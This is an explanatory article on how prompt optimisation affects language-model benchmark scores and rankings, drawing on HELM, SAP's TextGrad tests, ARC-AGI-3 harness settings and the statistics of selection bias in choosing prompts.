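| Answer format | Disappears | Mostly stays | Stays |
| Room to reason | Stays | Mostly stays | Stays |
| Task conventions | Mostly stays | Disappears | Stays if some runs pass |
| Knowledge in labels | Stays | Disappears | Mostly stays |
| Stronger teacher's knowledge | Stays | Disappears | Disappears |

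Controlling for the parser is easiest, because it needs no new runs. The parser has to apply the same rule to the answers from both prompts, and it mustn't be too lenient. The reply about Tom's trees contains 8, 80, 130 and 39 as well as 91, so a parser that accepted the right number anywhere in the text would give credit for many wrong answers.

Scrambling needs more care with large models. Jerry Wei and colleagues show that these models may follow false labels, so a lower score could mean that the scrambled prompt misled the model. Blanking out the content is safer. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half the words in their demonstrations with "XXX", the largest Qwen2.5 model did about as well as before, and sometimes slightly better. For demonstrations that include reasoning, the effect depends on what is scrambled. Min and colleagues cite a study by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh in which wrong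 equations did little harm, but reasoning taken from a different question did a lot of harm.

The own-teacher control fails if the model never passes the metric. It also requires switching off the plain labelled examples that DSPy now adds by default, because they put human answers directly into the prompt. Khattab and colleagues came close to this control on GSM8K when they compared self-written reasoning with human reasoning. Llama2-13b-chat scored 43.3% on the development questions with its own reasoning in the prompt and 34.3% with human reasoning. The optimiser had used those questions to choose among the self-written demonstrations, which inflates the first figure somewhat. Even so, the results don't suggest that the model needed people to show it how to reason about these problems.

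## Does the ranking of models change when each gets its own prompt?

If a better prompt raised every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change. A model overtakes another only if its gain exceeds the other's by more than the gap between them. For example, a model that trails by 5 points has to gain more than 6 if the other gains 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models this way in the chess tests by Lesort and colleagues.

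Two other studies looked for such changes in ranking across many tasks, and both found them often. But most were between models with similar scores, and several of the larger changes happened because the original prompt or scoring rule suited some models much better than others.

### A public leaderboard with better prompts

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a Stanford project that publishes the scores of many models, usually with one fixed prompt per benchmark. *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) connected HELM to DSPy and tested each model with five kinds of prompt. HELM's own prompt and a version of it in DSPy's format asked only for an answer. A third prompt also asked for a chain of thought. Optimisers produced the other two. Random search added bootstrapped demonstrations, and MIPROv2 added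 them and also rewrote the instruction.

The first version of the study, from November 2025, covered four models, and a later version covers six. Across those six, the best of the five prompts beats HELM's by an average of 6 points over seven benchmarks. The gains range from 2.3 points for OpenAI's o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model. The ranking of the models changes on five of the seven benchmarks.

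With the original four models, the average gain was about 4 points and the ranking changed on three benchmarks. The ranking was likely to change more often with six models anyway, because six models form 15 pairs on each benchmark and four form only 6.

All three ranking changes in the four-model version were swaps between models ranked next to each other. The table shows one model's lead over the other in percentage points, with a minus sign where it was behind.

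| Benchmark | Whose lead | HELM's prompt | Same chain-of-thought prompt for both | Best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet over o3 Mini | −0.8 | +3.5 | +2.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | GPT-4o over Gemini 2.0 Flash | −2.9 | +7.6 | +6.5 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet over o3 Mini | −13.0 | +1.1 | +0.6 |

All three swaps also happened when both models got the same prompt, as long as it asked for reasoning. Choosing the best prompt for each model then made all three leads slightly smaller. So these rankings changed because the shared prompt improved, and individual prompts contributed little.

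MedCalc-Bench, in which the model reads a patient's notes and works out a value such as a risk score, shows why the ranking can change. o3 Mini is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem before answering even if the prompt doesn't ask it to. It scored 34.0% with HELM's prompt and 34.2% with the chain-of-thought prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Aali and colleagues ran without its built-in reasoning mode, went from 21.0% to 35.3%. o3 Mini's original 13-point lead was therefore mostly due to the prompt, not a difference in medical knowledge.

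### What did the optimisers add?

On average, optimising the prompts added very little beyond asking for a chain of thought. In the six-model version, a chain of thought raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the optimised prompts reached 66.3%. The first version showed the same pattern, with 64.9% for a direct answer, 68.5% with a chain of thought and 68.6% with either optimiser.

MIPROv2's instruction for one medical task told the model that it worked in a busy emergency room and that the patient's life might depend on its accuracy. On MedCalc-Bench, MIPROv2's prompts scored within one point of the plain chain-of-thought prompt for all four models.

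Differences were larger on single benchmarks and went in both directions. Random search raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro from 67.6% with the plain chain-of-thought prompt to 71.1%, but lowered its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 52.5% to 49.3%.

The optimised prompts were also much longer. Compared with HELM's instruction, the chain-of-thought prompt added 164 tokens to every question, while random search added an average of 1,779 and MIPROv2 an average of 1,694. Over 1,000 questions, random search uses about 1.6 million more input tokens than the chain-of-thought prompt, for a gain of a tenth of a point. These figures leave out the reasoning the models write, which also costs money.

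These tests probably understate what optimisers can do in a pipeline. Every task used a single model call, and Aali and colleagues allowed at most three bootstrapped and three labelled demonstrations. Chen's large gains with GEPA came mostly in pipelines that search for documents, where an instruction can specify how to search. On a single exam question, an instruction may have little to add once the model is reasoning.

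Aali and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a model that reasons should be less sensitive to its prompt. Write the probability of an answer y to a question x, given a prompt p, as a sum over all the chains of thought τ that the model might write:

P(y | x, p) = Σ P(τ | x, p) · P(y | x, τ)

If a new prompt changes only how likely each chain of thought is, it can't shift the answer probabilities by more than it shifts the chain probabilities. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% of the time and the runner-up 20%. The first answer remains the most likely unless the new prompt moves at least 25 percentage points of probability from some chains to others.

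This argument needs two assumptions that may be false. The first is that the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning, which isn't the case if, for example, the prompt also changes how the model writes the final answer. The second is that reasoning widens the favourite answer's lead, which seems plausible, but the argument doesn't prove it.

There is also some evidence that reasoning protects a model only slightly against changes to its prompt. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added typos and extra spaces to questions and deleted minor words. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.79 points when it answered directly and 2.38 when it wrote out its reasoning first. These changes damaged the question, which is different from rewording the instruction.

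### How solid are the swaps?

Aali and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each score. Combining two models' intervals, treating their scores as independent, gives a rough margin of error for each lead in the table. With the best prompts, this margin is about ±4 points on MMLU-Pro and MedCalc-Bench and ±3 on GSM8K. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would probably narrow these margins somewhat.

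On MMLU-Pro, the order of the models is unclear both before and after the prompt change, because both leads are smaller than the margin of error. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini had a real 13-point lead with HELM's prompt, and it really did lose that lead when each model got its own prompt. But Claude's new lead of 0.6 points is only about six questions out of 1,000, so the two models are effectively tied.

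Only GPT-4o's lead over Gemini on GSM8K is clearly outside the margin, and it may be partly due to Aali and colleagues limiting responses to under 200 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash never scored above about 84% on these school maths problems with any prompt, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model scored 93.0% in tests by Sadjoli and colleagues at SAP. The limit may have cut off some of the longer solutions before they reached an answer, which would have favoured GPT-4o if it wrote shorter ones.

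The "best prompt" scores are probably also a little too high, because the best of the five methods for each benchmark appears to have been picked by its test score. The optimisers did choose their individual prompts on separate validation questions. On GPQA, each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If five prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 2.7 points too high on average. The real figure is smaller because all five prompts were tested on the same questions. Claude's best GPQA score was only 2.7 points above its score with the plain chain-of-thought prompt, so luck could account for much of that gain.

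This bias matters less for averages over all seven benchmarks. In the four-model version, picking the best method for each model instead of giving every model the chain-of-thought prompt raised the average from 68.5% to 68.8%. Each optimiser ran only once per model and benchmark. A second run could have found different demonstrations and changed the order of some models with close scores.

### Five models at SAP

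Sadjoli and colleagues found much bigger changes in ranking. They tested five models from 2024, which they call A to E for confidentiality. A, B and C are closed commercial models, while D and E are open-weight models with 8 billion and 123 billion parameters. The eight tasks were three public benchmarks and five of SAP's own, such as answering questions about product documentation.

An optimiser called TextGrad rewrote the instruction for each model and task. It used GPT-4o to critique the instruction based on a few of the model's answers and to generate a new one. The new instruction replaced the old one only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation examples. The process repeated 24 times.

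Sadjoli and colleagues compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs of models. If C pairs keep their order, D pairs reverse it, and there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Five models form ten pairs. Tau is 1 if all ten pairs keep their order and −1 if all ten reverse. A tau of 0.4 means that seven pairs keep their order and three reverse, since (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Randomly reordering the models gives a tau of 0 on average, but with only five models, about 24% of the possible orderings give 0.4 or more.

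| Task | Test examples | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routing requests to a digital assistant | 158 | 0.95 |
| Questions about product documentation | 61 | 0.53 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 833 | 0.40 |
| Extracting data from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |
| GSM8K | 300 | 0.11 |
| Text-to-SQL | 56 | 0.00 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 500 | −0.11 |
| Acting as a product consultant | 74 | −0.40 |

The average tau is 0.23, so about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. On at least five of the eight tasks, a different model came first after optimisation. In the four-model study by Aali and colleagues, 39 of the 42 pairs kept their order, and the average tau was 0.86.

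The MMLU scores in the SAP paper's results table are unusable because three of the four columns repeat the GSM8K scores exactly. The printed scores rank Model D first on MMLU after the instructions were rewritten, but according to the text, Model B came first. The reported tau of 0.40 seems to come from the correct data, because the printed scores would give 0.20. Leaving MMLU out lowers the average tau only slightly, to 0.21.

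#### Big moves and tiny ones

Tau counts every swap equally, whether the models are 0.2 points apart or 50. On OpenbookQA, Model A rose from 66.4% to 96.8%, while no other model moved by more than 1.6 points. This reversed three pairs. The other two reversals were among models that scored between 95% and 98% both times, and one of those pairs ended three questions apart out of 500. Although tau is negative, the main change was that one model rose from a very low score to join a group that was already almost level.

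On the consultant task, Model C fell from first place to last. Its score dropped by only 3.4 points, while the other four models' scores rose by between 6 and 11. GPT-4o graded these answers from one to five, so Model C lost an average of about a seventh of a grade across 74 answers. The gains in the other models are more convincing than Model C's decline.

The biggest change was on the delivery notes. Model B, which had been returning "null", went from 24.6% to 73.1% and passed models A and C, which had been far ahead of it. Anyone who chose a model with the original prompt would have rejected B because of a fault that a new instruction largely fixed. This is the best argument for optimising the prompt before choosing a model, though reading a few of B's answers would also have revealed the problem.

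Close scores also make the original rankings unreliable. On GSM8K, all five models began between 80.7% and 85.0%, a range of 13 questions out of 300. If two models truly differed by 2 points, they would come out in the same order on two separate sets of 300 questions only about 61% of the time, even with no change of prompt. If every pair were that close, the average tau between the two tests would be about 0.23, the same as SAP's figure. Sadjoli and colleagues used the same questions before and after, so this doesn't explain their result, but it does show that a tau of 0.23 can occur without any change of prompt when models are this close.

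Each optimisation was run only once, so we can't tell how much of the change in ranking would happen again. For Text-to-SQL, SAP also had only 56 examples and tested on all of them, including those it had already used for training and validation. Model E rose from fourth place to first on that task, but these numbers don't show whether it would do as well on new requests.

When Sadjoli and colleagues optimised both instructions and demonstrations with MIPRO on the three public benchmarks, the average tau was 0.36. Model D again came first on GSM8K, with 94.7% against Model B's 93.0%, a difference of five questions.

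### How much of this is the scoring?

Model B's "null" answers were real failures, but a strict scorer can also move models up and down the ranking even when the quality of their answers stays the same. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts per benchmark and compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's correlation. Like tau, it runs from −1 to 1, but it gives more weight to models that move several places.

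On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the rankings of four open-weight models hardly agreed from one prompt to another when researchers used a traditional scoring method, based on the probability a model assigns to each option. The average correlation between rankings was 0.30. It rose to 0.92 when another language model judged the written answers. On the MATH benchmark, the correlation was 0.96 whether a language model or the ordinary scoring program graded the answers, because the program could already recognise different ways of writing the same expression.

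Better scoring didn't remove the problem on harder questions. On a difficult subset of GPQA, it raised the correlation for the same four models from 0.15 to only 0.50. People also marked one model's answers to 50 of these questions under all 12 prompts. The model was right every time or wrong every time on just 52% of the questions, compared with 73% for the six benchmarks combined. So the wording did change whether some answers were correct, particularly when the model was probably unsure.

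Hua and colleagues used paraphrases, which add no demonstrations or advice. Their result therefore suggests that rewording a shared prompt matters less than people had thought. It provides little evidence about the effect of giving one model instructions to reason or demonstrations of what a company means by "Dimension Count".

Romanou and colleagues report more fragile rankings. They compared six open-weight models before and after changes that preserved a question's meaning, such as extra line breaks, quotation marks or typos. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only one of the 15 pairs of models swapped order, so the correlations between the rankings before and after are more informative. Adding spaces around punctuation or splitting words gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 without demonstrations, slightly below the 0.94 that one swap between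 neighbours would produce. Adding quotation marks or line breaks gave 0.63 to 0.67, about the same as one model falling three places.

Some models were far more sensitive to prompt changes than others. With the worst kind of padding on each of six benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points on average and Qwen3 32B lost 5.4. GPT-5 lost only 0.8, but it lost 9.3 with the worst word-level changes, such as typos. A leaderboard with tidy prompts doesn't show these differences.

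### Do the newest models still change places?

The models in the two main studies date from 2024 and 2025, and many newer ones reason by default. If the main fault of the old shared prompts was that they lacked an instruction to reason, that fault should affect rankings less now. The chess results show that default reasoning hasn't eliminated all ranking changes.

*Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) gives a more recent example, from November, in which models had to recommend what a learner could study next. With one prompt, Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate. With a second, three other models found every correct set of recommendations. With a third, four models got everything right, while GPT-5.6 Terra did worse than it had with the second.

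These prompts gave the models different amounts of information about which topics must come before others, so they set somewhat different tasks. A company should choose its model by the scores with this information if it can supply it, and by the scores without it otherwise. Both rankings are valid, but an average over all the prompts wouldn't show how the models would perform in any real product.

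### When one contributor chooses the prompt

In the studies so far, every model got the same opportunity to improve. On a public leaderboard, one developer may put more effort into its prompts than another. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested how this could affect a ranking of embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that a program can find texts with similar meanings by comparing their lists. Many of these models accept a short instruction in front of the text, and the MTEB leaderboard lets contributors supply their own instructions.

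Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran six small open-weight models on 11 tasks with about 40 instructions per task. On a task about Amazon reviews, one of the models, KaLM, scored 95.8% with its best instruction, which named the task, and 80.8% with its worst, "Assign a category to this text:".

The models were then ranked on each task by how many other models they beat. The table shows the average rank over 1,000 random resamplings of the tasks and prompts.

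| Model | Default prompts for all | Its best prompts, others' defaults | Its best prompts, others' worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| e5-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| bge-large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| bge-base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| bge-small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

The paper's most striking result is in the last column, where any of the six models can come first. But for any model to be able to come first, one person has to choose bad prompts for all the others, which no contributor to a public leaderboard can do. A company could do it in its own announcement, where it runs its competitors' models as well as its own.

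Rankings change only modestly in the middle column, which is closer to how MTEB works. The top two models keep their places, and the two lowest rise by about one place. In the paper's main text, bge-large rises from fifth to third and overtakes e5-large, but its average rank hardly changes with resampling. Even these small gains are somewhat overstated, because Kostiuk and Enevoldsen picked each model's best prompts using test scores.

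The three bge models had the most to gain because their default instruction was poor. The leaderboard used "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" for every task, including judging the sentiment of tweets. A developer who replaced it with a more suitable instruction would deserve the higher ranking. However, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also found that most of the models' published scores were above the median for the instructions they tried. Some contributors may already have been reporting scores from their luckiest prompt, perhaps without realising it.

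## What would a fair comparison of models or systems look like?

A comparison of two models can be fair for one purpose and misleading for another. A company whose customers will type questions straight into the model needs to know how well each model handles ordinary wording. If its engineers will spend a week on the prompt first, the company needs to know how well each model performs after that work.

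Researchers use or have proposed four main protocols, which differ in what they hold equal.

| Protocol | Same for every model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One static prompt | The exact text | How well does each model do with this wording? |
| Many prompts | The collection of texts | How well does each model do with a typical wording, and how much does wording matter? |
| Same optimiser | The method, data and budget | How well would each model do for a developer who follows this recipe? |
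| Best effort | The test itself | How well does each model do in the hands of people who know it? |

### One prompt for everyone

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) defended using the same prompt for every model. They accepted that more elaborate prompts would produce higher scores, but they wanted to push developers towards models that respond reliably to plain language, without "model-specific incantations". On this view, needing special wording is a fault in a model, and the score should reflect it. A static prompt also takes few resources and is easy for others to reuse.

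A shared prompt may suit one model better than another. HELM's tests include an example from HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short description. OPT 175B, a model from Meta, scored 79.1% when each ending came in a separate prompt, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when all four endings came in one prompt with five demonstrations. Both formats are ordinary, and the better one varied from model to model.

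HELM's argument also requires testing a model with more than one wording of the prompt. A high score with one prompt might mean that the model does well with any sensible wording, or only that this wording happens to suit it.

### Many prompts

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) did this in *State of What Art?*, with 20 models, 39 tasks and many paraphrases of each instruction. They recommend different summary numbers for different readers. The average over prompts suits people who want a model that works however the user phrases a request. The maximum suits a developer who is building one application and can pick the wording. They also propose a combined score,

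C = M × (1 − (M − A))

where M is the model's best score and A its average, both as fractions. A model that averages 70% with a best score of 75% gets 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.71. One that averages 65% with a best score of 80% gets 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. The second model would be the better choice for a developer with time to find that best prompt, so it seems more useful to publish M and A separately than to combine them.

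The drawback is cost. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so 100 prompts would take 1.4 million model calls per model. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, describe a method called PromptEval that runs only a small sample of the pairs of prompts and questions and estimates the rest. In its simplest form, the chance that the model answers question j correctly with prompt i is

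P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

where θᵢ measures how good the prompt is and βⱼ how hard the question is. If θ is 1 and β is 0, the chance is 73%. For a harder question with a β of 2, the same prompt has a 27% chance. Each answer therefore provides information about every other question with that prompt, and about every other prompt with that question. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the distribution of scores over 100 prompts with about as many calls as two ordinary evaluations.

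The distribution of scores across prompts is more useful than the average alone. A company whose customers write their own prompts might look at the score that 95% of prompts exceed, while a developer with a good prompt engineer would look at scores near the top.

All of these numbers depend on which prompts go into the collection. A hundred paraphrases of "answer the question" will all leave out the same things. If none of them asks for reasoning, averaging over them will disadvantage a model that reasons only on request as much as HELM's single prompt did. A large collection can also include clumsy prompts that nobody would use, and a model shouldn't lose much credit for doing badly with those.

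### The same optimiser for each model

Khattab and colleagues propose comparing models "with program P when compiled with strategy S", where they use "compiled" to mean run through an optimiser. The evaluator fixes the program, optimiser, training data and metric, and lets the prompt differ between models. This is closer to what developers do when they switch models.

Using the same optimiser for every model doesn't remove all favouritism, because its developers chose its default settings, such as the number of demonstrations, while working with particular models. In the chess tests, BootstrapFewShot helped Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and hurt GPT-5.6 Luna. Applying it to both treats them equally, but a developer using Luna would have kept the original prompt. A sensible protocol therefore includes the original prompt among the candidates for every model.

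A fair comparison should also specify which model acts as the teacher that generates the demonstrations. If every model uses demonstrations from the same strong teacher, the comparison partly measures how well each model uses outside help. If each model generates its own demonstrations, a weak model may never produce any. Both comparisons are reasonable, but their results shouldn't be mixed in one table.

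Giving each model an equal budget also requires choosing a unit, such as program runs or money. If the budget is counted in runs, a model that writes more gets more computation. On the chess puzzles, Luna would write about a hundred times as much text as Flash Lite in the same number of runs. If the budget is counted in money, the cheaper model gets more tries. Money is probably the more relevant unit for a company with a fixed budget.

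Even a strict limit leaves some effort uncounted. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, holds a contest that puts every entry under the same restrictions. For its ARC-AGI-3 test, the entry in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, had nine hours on one graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The preparation, which did not count toward the nine hours, included compressing a 176-billion-parameter model and training a smaller one on recorded runs to speed it up. The contest fairly compares what entries can do on that hardware, but one team may have done far more work beforehand than another.

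### How many prompts did each team try?

Suppose two equally good systems each average 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, over all the prompts a developer might reasonably write. One team tries 20 prompts on its system and reports the best score, while the other tries only one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the first team can expect to report 60 + 1.87 × 3 = 65.6%, and the second 60%.

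The first team has a 20/21, or 95%, chance of reporting the higher score, because each of the 21 prompts is equally likely to score highest and 20 of them belong to that team.

If the team measured its scores precisely, the 65.6% is real, and a customer who uses the winning prompt will get better results. With few validation questions, some of the 5.6 points would be luck. But the gap doesn't show which system is better, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 19 prompts can't know that.

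*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes that papers report the expected best score for each number of tries instead of one best score. The paper is about hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training a model, but the arithmetic is the same for prompts.

Researchers can calculate this from tries they have already made. Suppose they have tested B prompts at random, with scores v₁ to v_B in ascending order. The chance that a random prompt scores no more than vᵢ is about i/B, so the chance that n prompts all do is (i/B)ⁿ. The expected best score of n tries is then

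E(n) = Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

For five prompts that scored 52, 58, 60, 62 and 68, the expected best score is 60.0 for one try, 62.9 for two and 65.9 for five. The last figure is below 68 because another team's five tries might not include such a good prompt.

The curves for two systems can cross. The next table compares the variable system from before, which averages 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points, to a steady system that averages 62% with a standard deviation of 1 point.

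| Prompts tried | Steady system | Variable system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| 20 | 63.9 | 65.6 |
| 100 | 64.5 | 67.5 |

A developer should choose the steady system if they will write only one prompt, and the variable system if they will test 20. Dodge and colleagues found this kind of reversal when they compared two ways of sorting film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected score when up to 10 settings were tried, and a neural network did better with more.

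The formula assumes each try is independent, which is true of random search but not of optimisers such as GEPA, where new prompts build on earlier ones. To draw the curve for GEPA, researchers must run the whole search several times and average the best score so far at each point. This takes a lot of compute, but even three searches would show whether one good result was unusual.

### When only one side gets tuned

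Papers that introduce a new system often compare it with a baseline, an existing system it should beat. Researchers spend months on their own system and may run the baseline once, with a prompt from an earlier paper. Suppose the new system scores 66% and the baseline 60%. If the researchers tried 20 prompts for their system and the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, as above, choosing the best prompt could account for 5.6 of the 6 points.

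Unequal tuning can mislead a whole field for some time. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retested the LSTM, an older neural network design that newer ones had apparently beaten. When they used an automatic search to tune it as carefully as its rivals, it outperformed them.

Hand-tuning is even harder to account for than an optimiser's search, which at least leaves a log. Each time a researcher reads some wrong answers and edits the prompt, they are making another try, and hardly anyone counts these tries.

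The best solution is to give the baseline the same optimiser and budget. If that is impractical, the researchers can compare both systems at the number of tries the baseline got. If the baseline got one try, the new system's score should be the average over its 20 prompts, not the best of them. If that average is 60.4%, the new design itself has added very little, and tuning the old one would probably produce most of the gain.

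When the new system is an optimiser, the baseline should be a simple search with the same number of runs, because a comparison with the unoptimised prompt shows only that searching helps. Chen's write-and-test method, which tied with GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini, is a good example of such a baseline.

### Best effort, and the argument over ARC-AGI-3

A best-effort comparison lets each model's developer, or anyone else who knows the model well, choose how to run it. This suits a customer who will buy a finished product, but the score also partly reflects how skilled those people are at running the model.

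ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the test setup can matter. It is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The part of the setup at issue here is mainly what a model can remember between moves, not demonstrations.

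In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI criticised the standard setup for discarding its model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI changed it to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

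OpenAI recommends testing models with these settings because its own products use them. This is a good argument if you want to know what customers will get, although it comes from a company whose score had just tripled. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

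By September, ARC Prize was testing models both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two setups measure different things. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

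Each figure is the best of six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard setup, depending on the level, and were all above 96% with the adapter. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level, at $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000, so requiring equal spending would not have narrowed the gap.

In November, which model came first depended on the setup. The standard scores in this table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the others come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

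| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gave Fable's standard score as 79%, which doesn't affect the order. ARC Prize's results table doesn't say which setup Fable's 97.7% came from, but it is too high to be the standard one.)

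Fable leads by 11 points with the standard setup, and Astra leads by about 2 with the adapted ones. Neither ranking is enough to tell which model is better at unfamiliar games. With the adapters, all three models score so close to the maximum that the test can hardly separate them. The standard setup does separate them, but it partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself. ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to do that, which is much like HELM's argument about special wording. OpenAI objects that its models learned in training to rely on private reasoning that stays available. The same interface can therefore handicap one company's models more than another's.

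According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize also reworded its standard shared prompt to explicitly invite models to write down context to carry forward with each action. Under the earlier wording, a model that replied with only an action would have had no notes to work from on its next move. So even a neutral prompt requires choices, and those choices can help some models more than others.

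It seems best to publish the scores from both setups with clear labels, as ARC Prize promised to do. But its results table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, even though the two scores come from different setups. With the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The new model therefore accounts for most of the rise and the new setup for the rest, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the role of the harness (the software around a model).

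People outside the big companies can get even more out of a model than its developer does. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built software that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this software, compared with 13.3% with the standard setup and 38.3% with settings from OpenAI, its developer.

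Some of that last gain came from extra tries. Zeng and colleagues ran Sol at one level of reasoning effort, repeated every game that scored below 80 at a higher level, and kept the better score. A system with a 60% chance of winning each game would win 84% of them with one retry after each loss, even if it learned nothing from the first attempt. Zeng and colleagues state their rule, so readers can allow for it.

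### What to report

A reader can judge most comparisons if the researchers publish the following:

- the full prompt for each system, including demonstrations, along with its tools, memory settings and limits on output length
- each system's score with a shared starting prompt as well as its score after tuning
- the optimiser and its version, the teacher, the metric, and which examples the researchers used to choose the prompt and which to score it
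- how many prompts they tried for each system, including the baseline and any edits by hand, and what the search cost in program runs and money
- the average and spread of the scores of all the prompts they tried, or the expected best score for each number of tries
- how many times they repeated the whole search, and how much the results varied

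## Can an optimised score overstate how well a system works?

When an optimiser keeps the highest-scoring prompt, that prompt's score tends to reflect luck as well as quality. The score therefore usually overstates how well the prompt works, even if each measurement was unbiased. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

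### Sixteen equally good prompts

Suppose 16 prompts would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and a developer scores them on 100 validation questions. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its random error, is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 points. With the same factor of 1.77 for the best of 16, the highest score will average about 70 + 1.77 × 4.6 = 78%, although the winning prompt's true accuracy is still 70%.

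This assumes that each prompt's errors are independent of the others'. In practice all 16 prompts answer the same 100 questions, and a question that defeats one prompt usually defeats most of them. Only questions where the prompts get different results can separate them. If any two prompts differ on a share d of the n questions, the winner's score is too high by about

1.77 × √(d/2n)

If their errors were independent, two of these prompts would differ on 42 of the 100 questions. If they differ on only 10, the winner would appear to be 74% accurate instead of 78%. In experiments in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), rewriting an instruction changed the result on roughly 3% to 20% of questions, which would put the winner's apparent accuracy between 72% and 76%. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes a similar effect in image classifiers,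 where similarity between models allowed a test set to be reused for longer.

A fresh test set removes the bias, because the chosen prompt will score 70% on average on questions that played no part in choosing it. The test set is needed even when nobody is training the model. Choosing a prompt by its score is enough to bias that score, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the problem can arise even if the model learns nothing from the validation questions.

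But a fresh test doesn't correct a bad choice of prompt. Suppose the original prompt has a true accuracy of 72% and is compared with the 16 others. If errors are independent, it will score highest only about one time in eight. The rest of the time, the developer will replace it with a worse prompt and will discover this only by testing both.

The problem can also arise with a single candidate. Suppose a rewrite makes a prompt 4 points worse, and the measured difference has a standard error of 4 points. The rewrite still has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, the apparent gain averages 2 points, and an optimiser that accepts any prompt scoring higher than the current one will keep the rewrite.

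### How large is the bias in real searches?

Hu and Tang measured the bias by scoring optimised prompts on 600 questions that the search never used. The table shows GEPA's average gains, in percentage points, after 1,000 program runs with 16 validation questions. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, answered the questions, and a larger one wrote the instructions.

| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on fresh questions |
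|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 (sorting bank customers' requests) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
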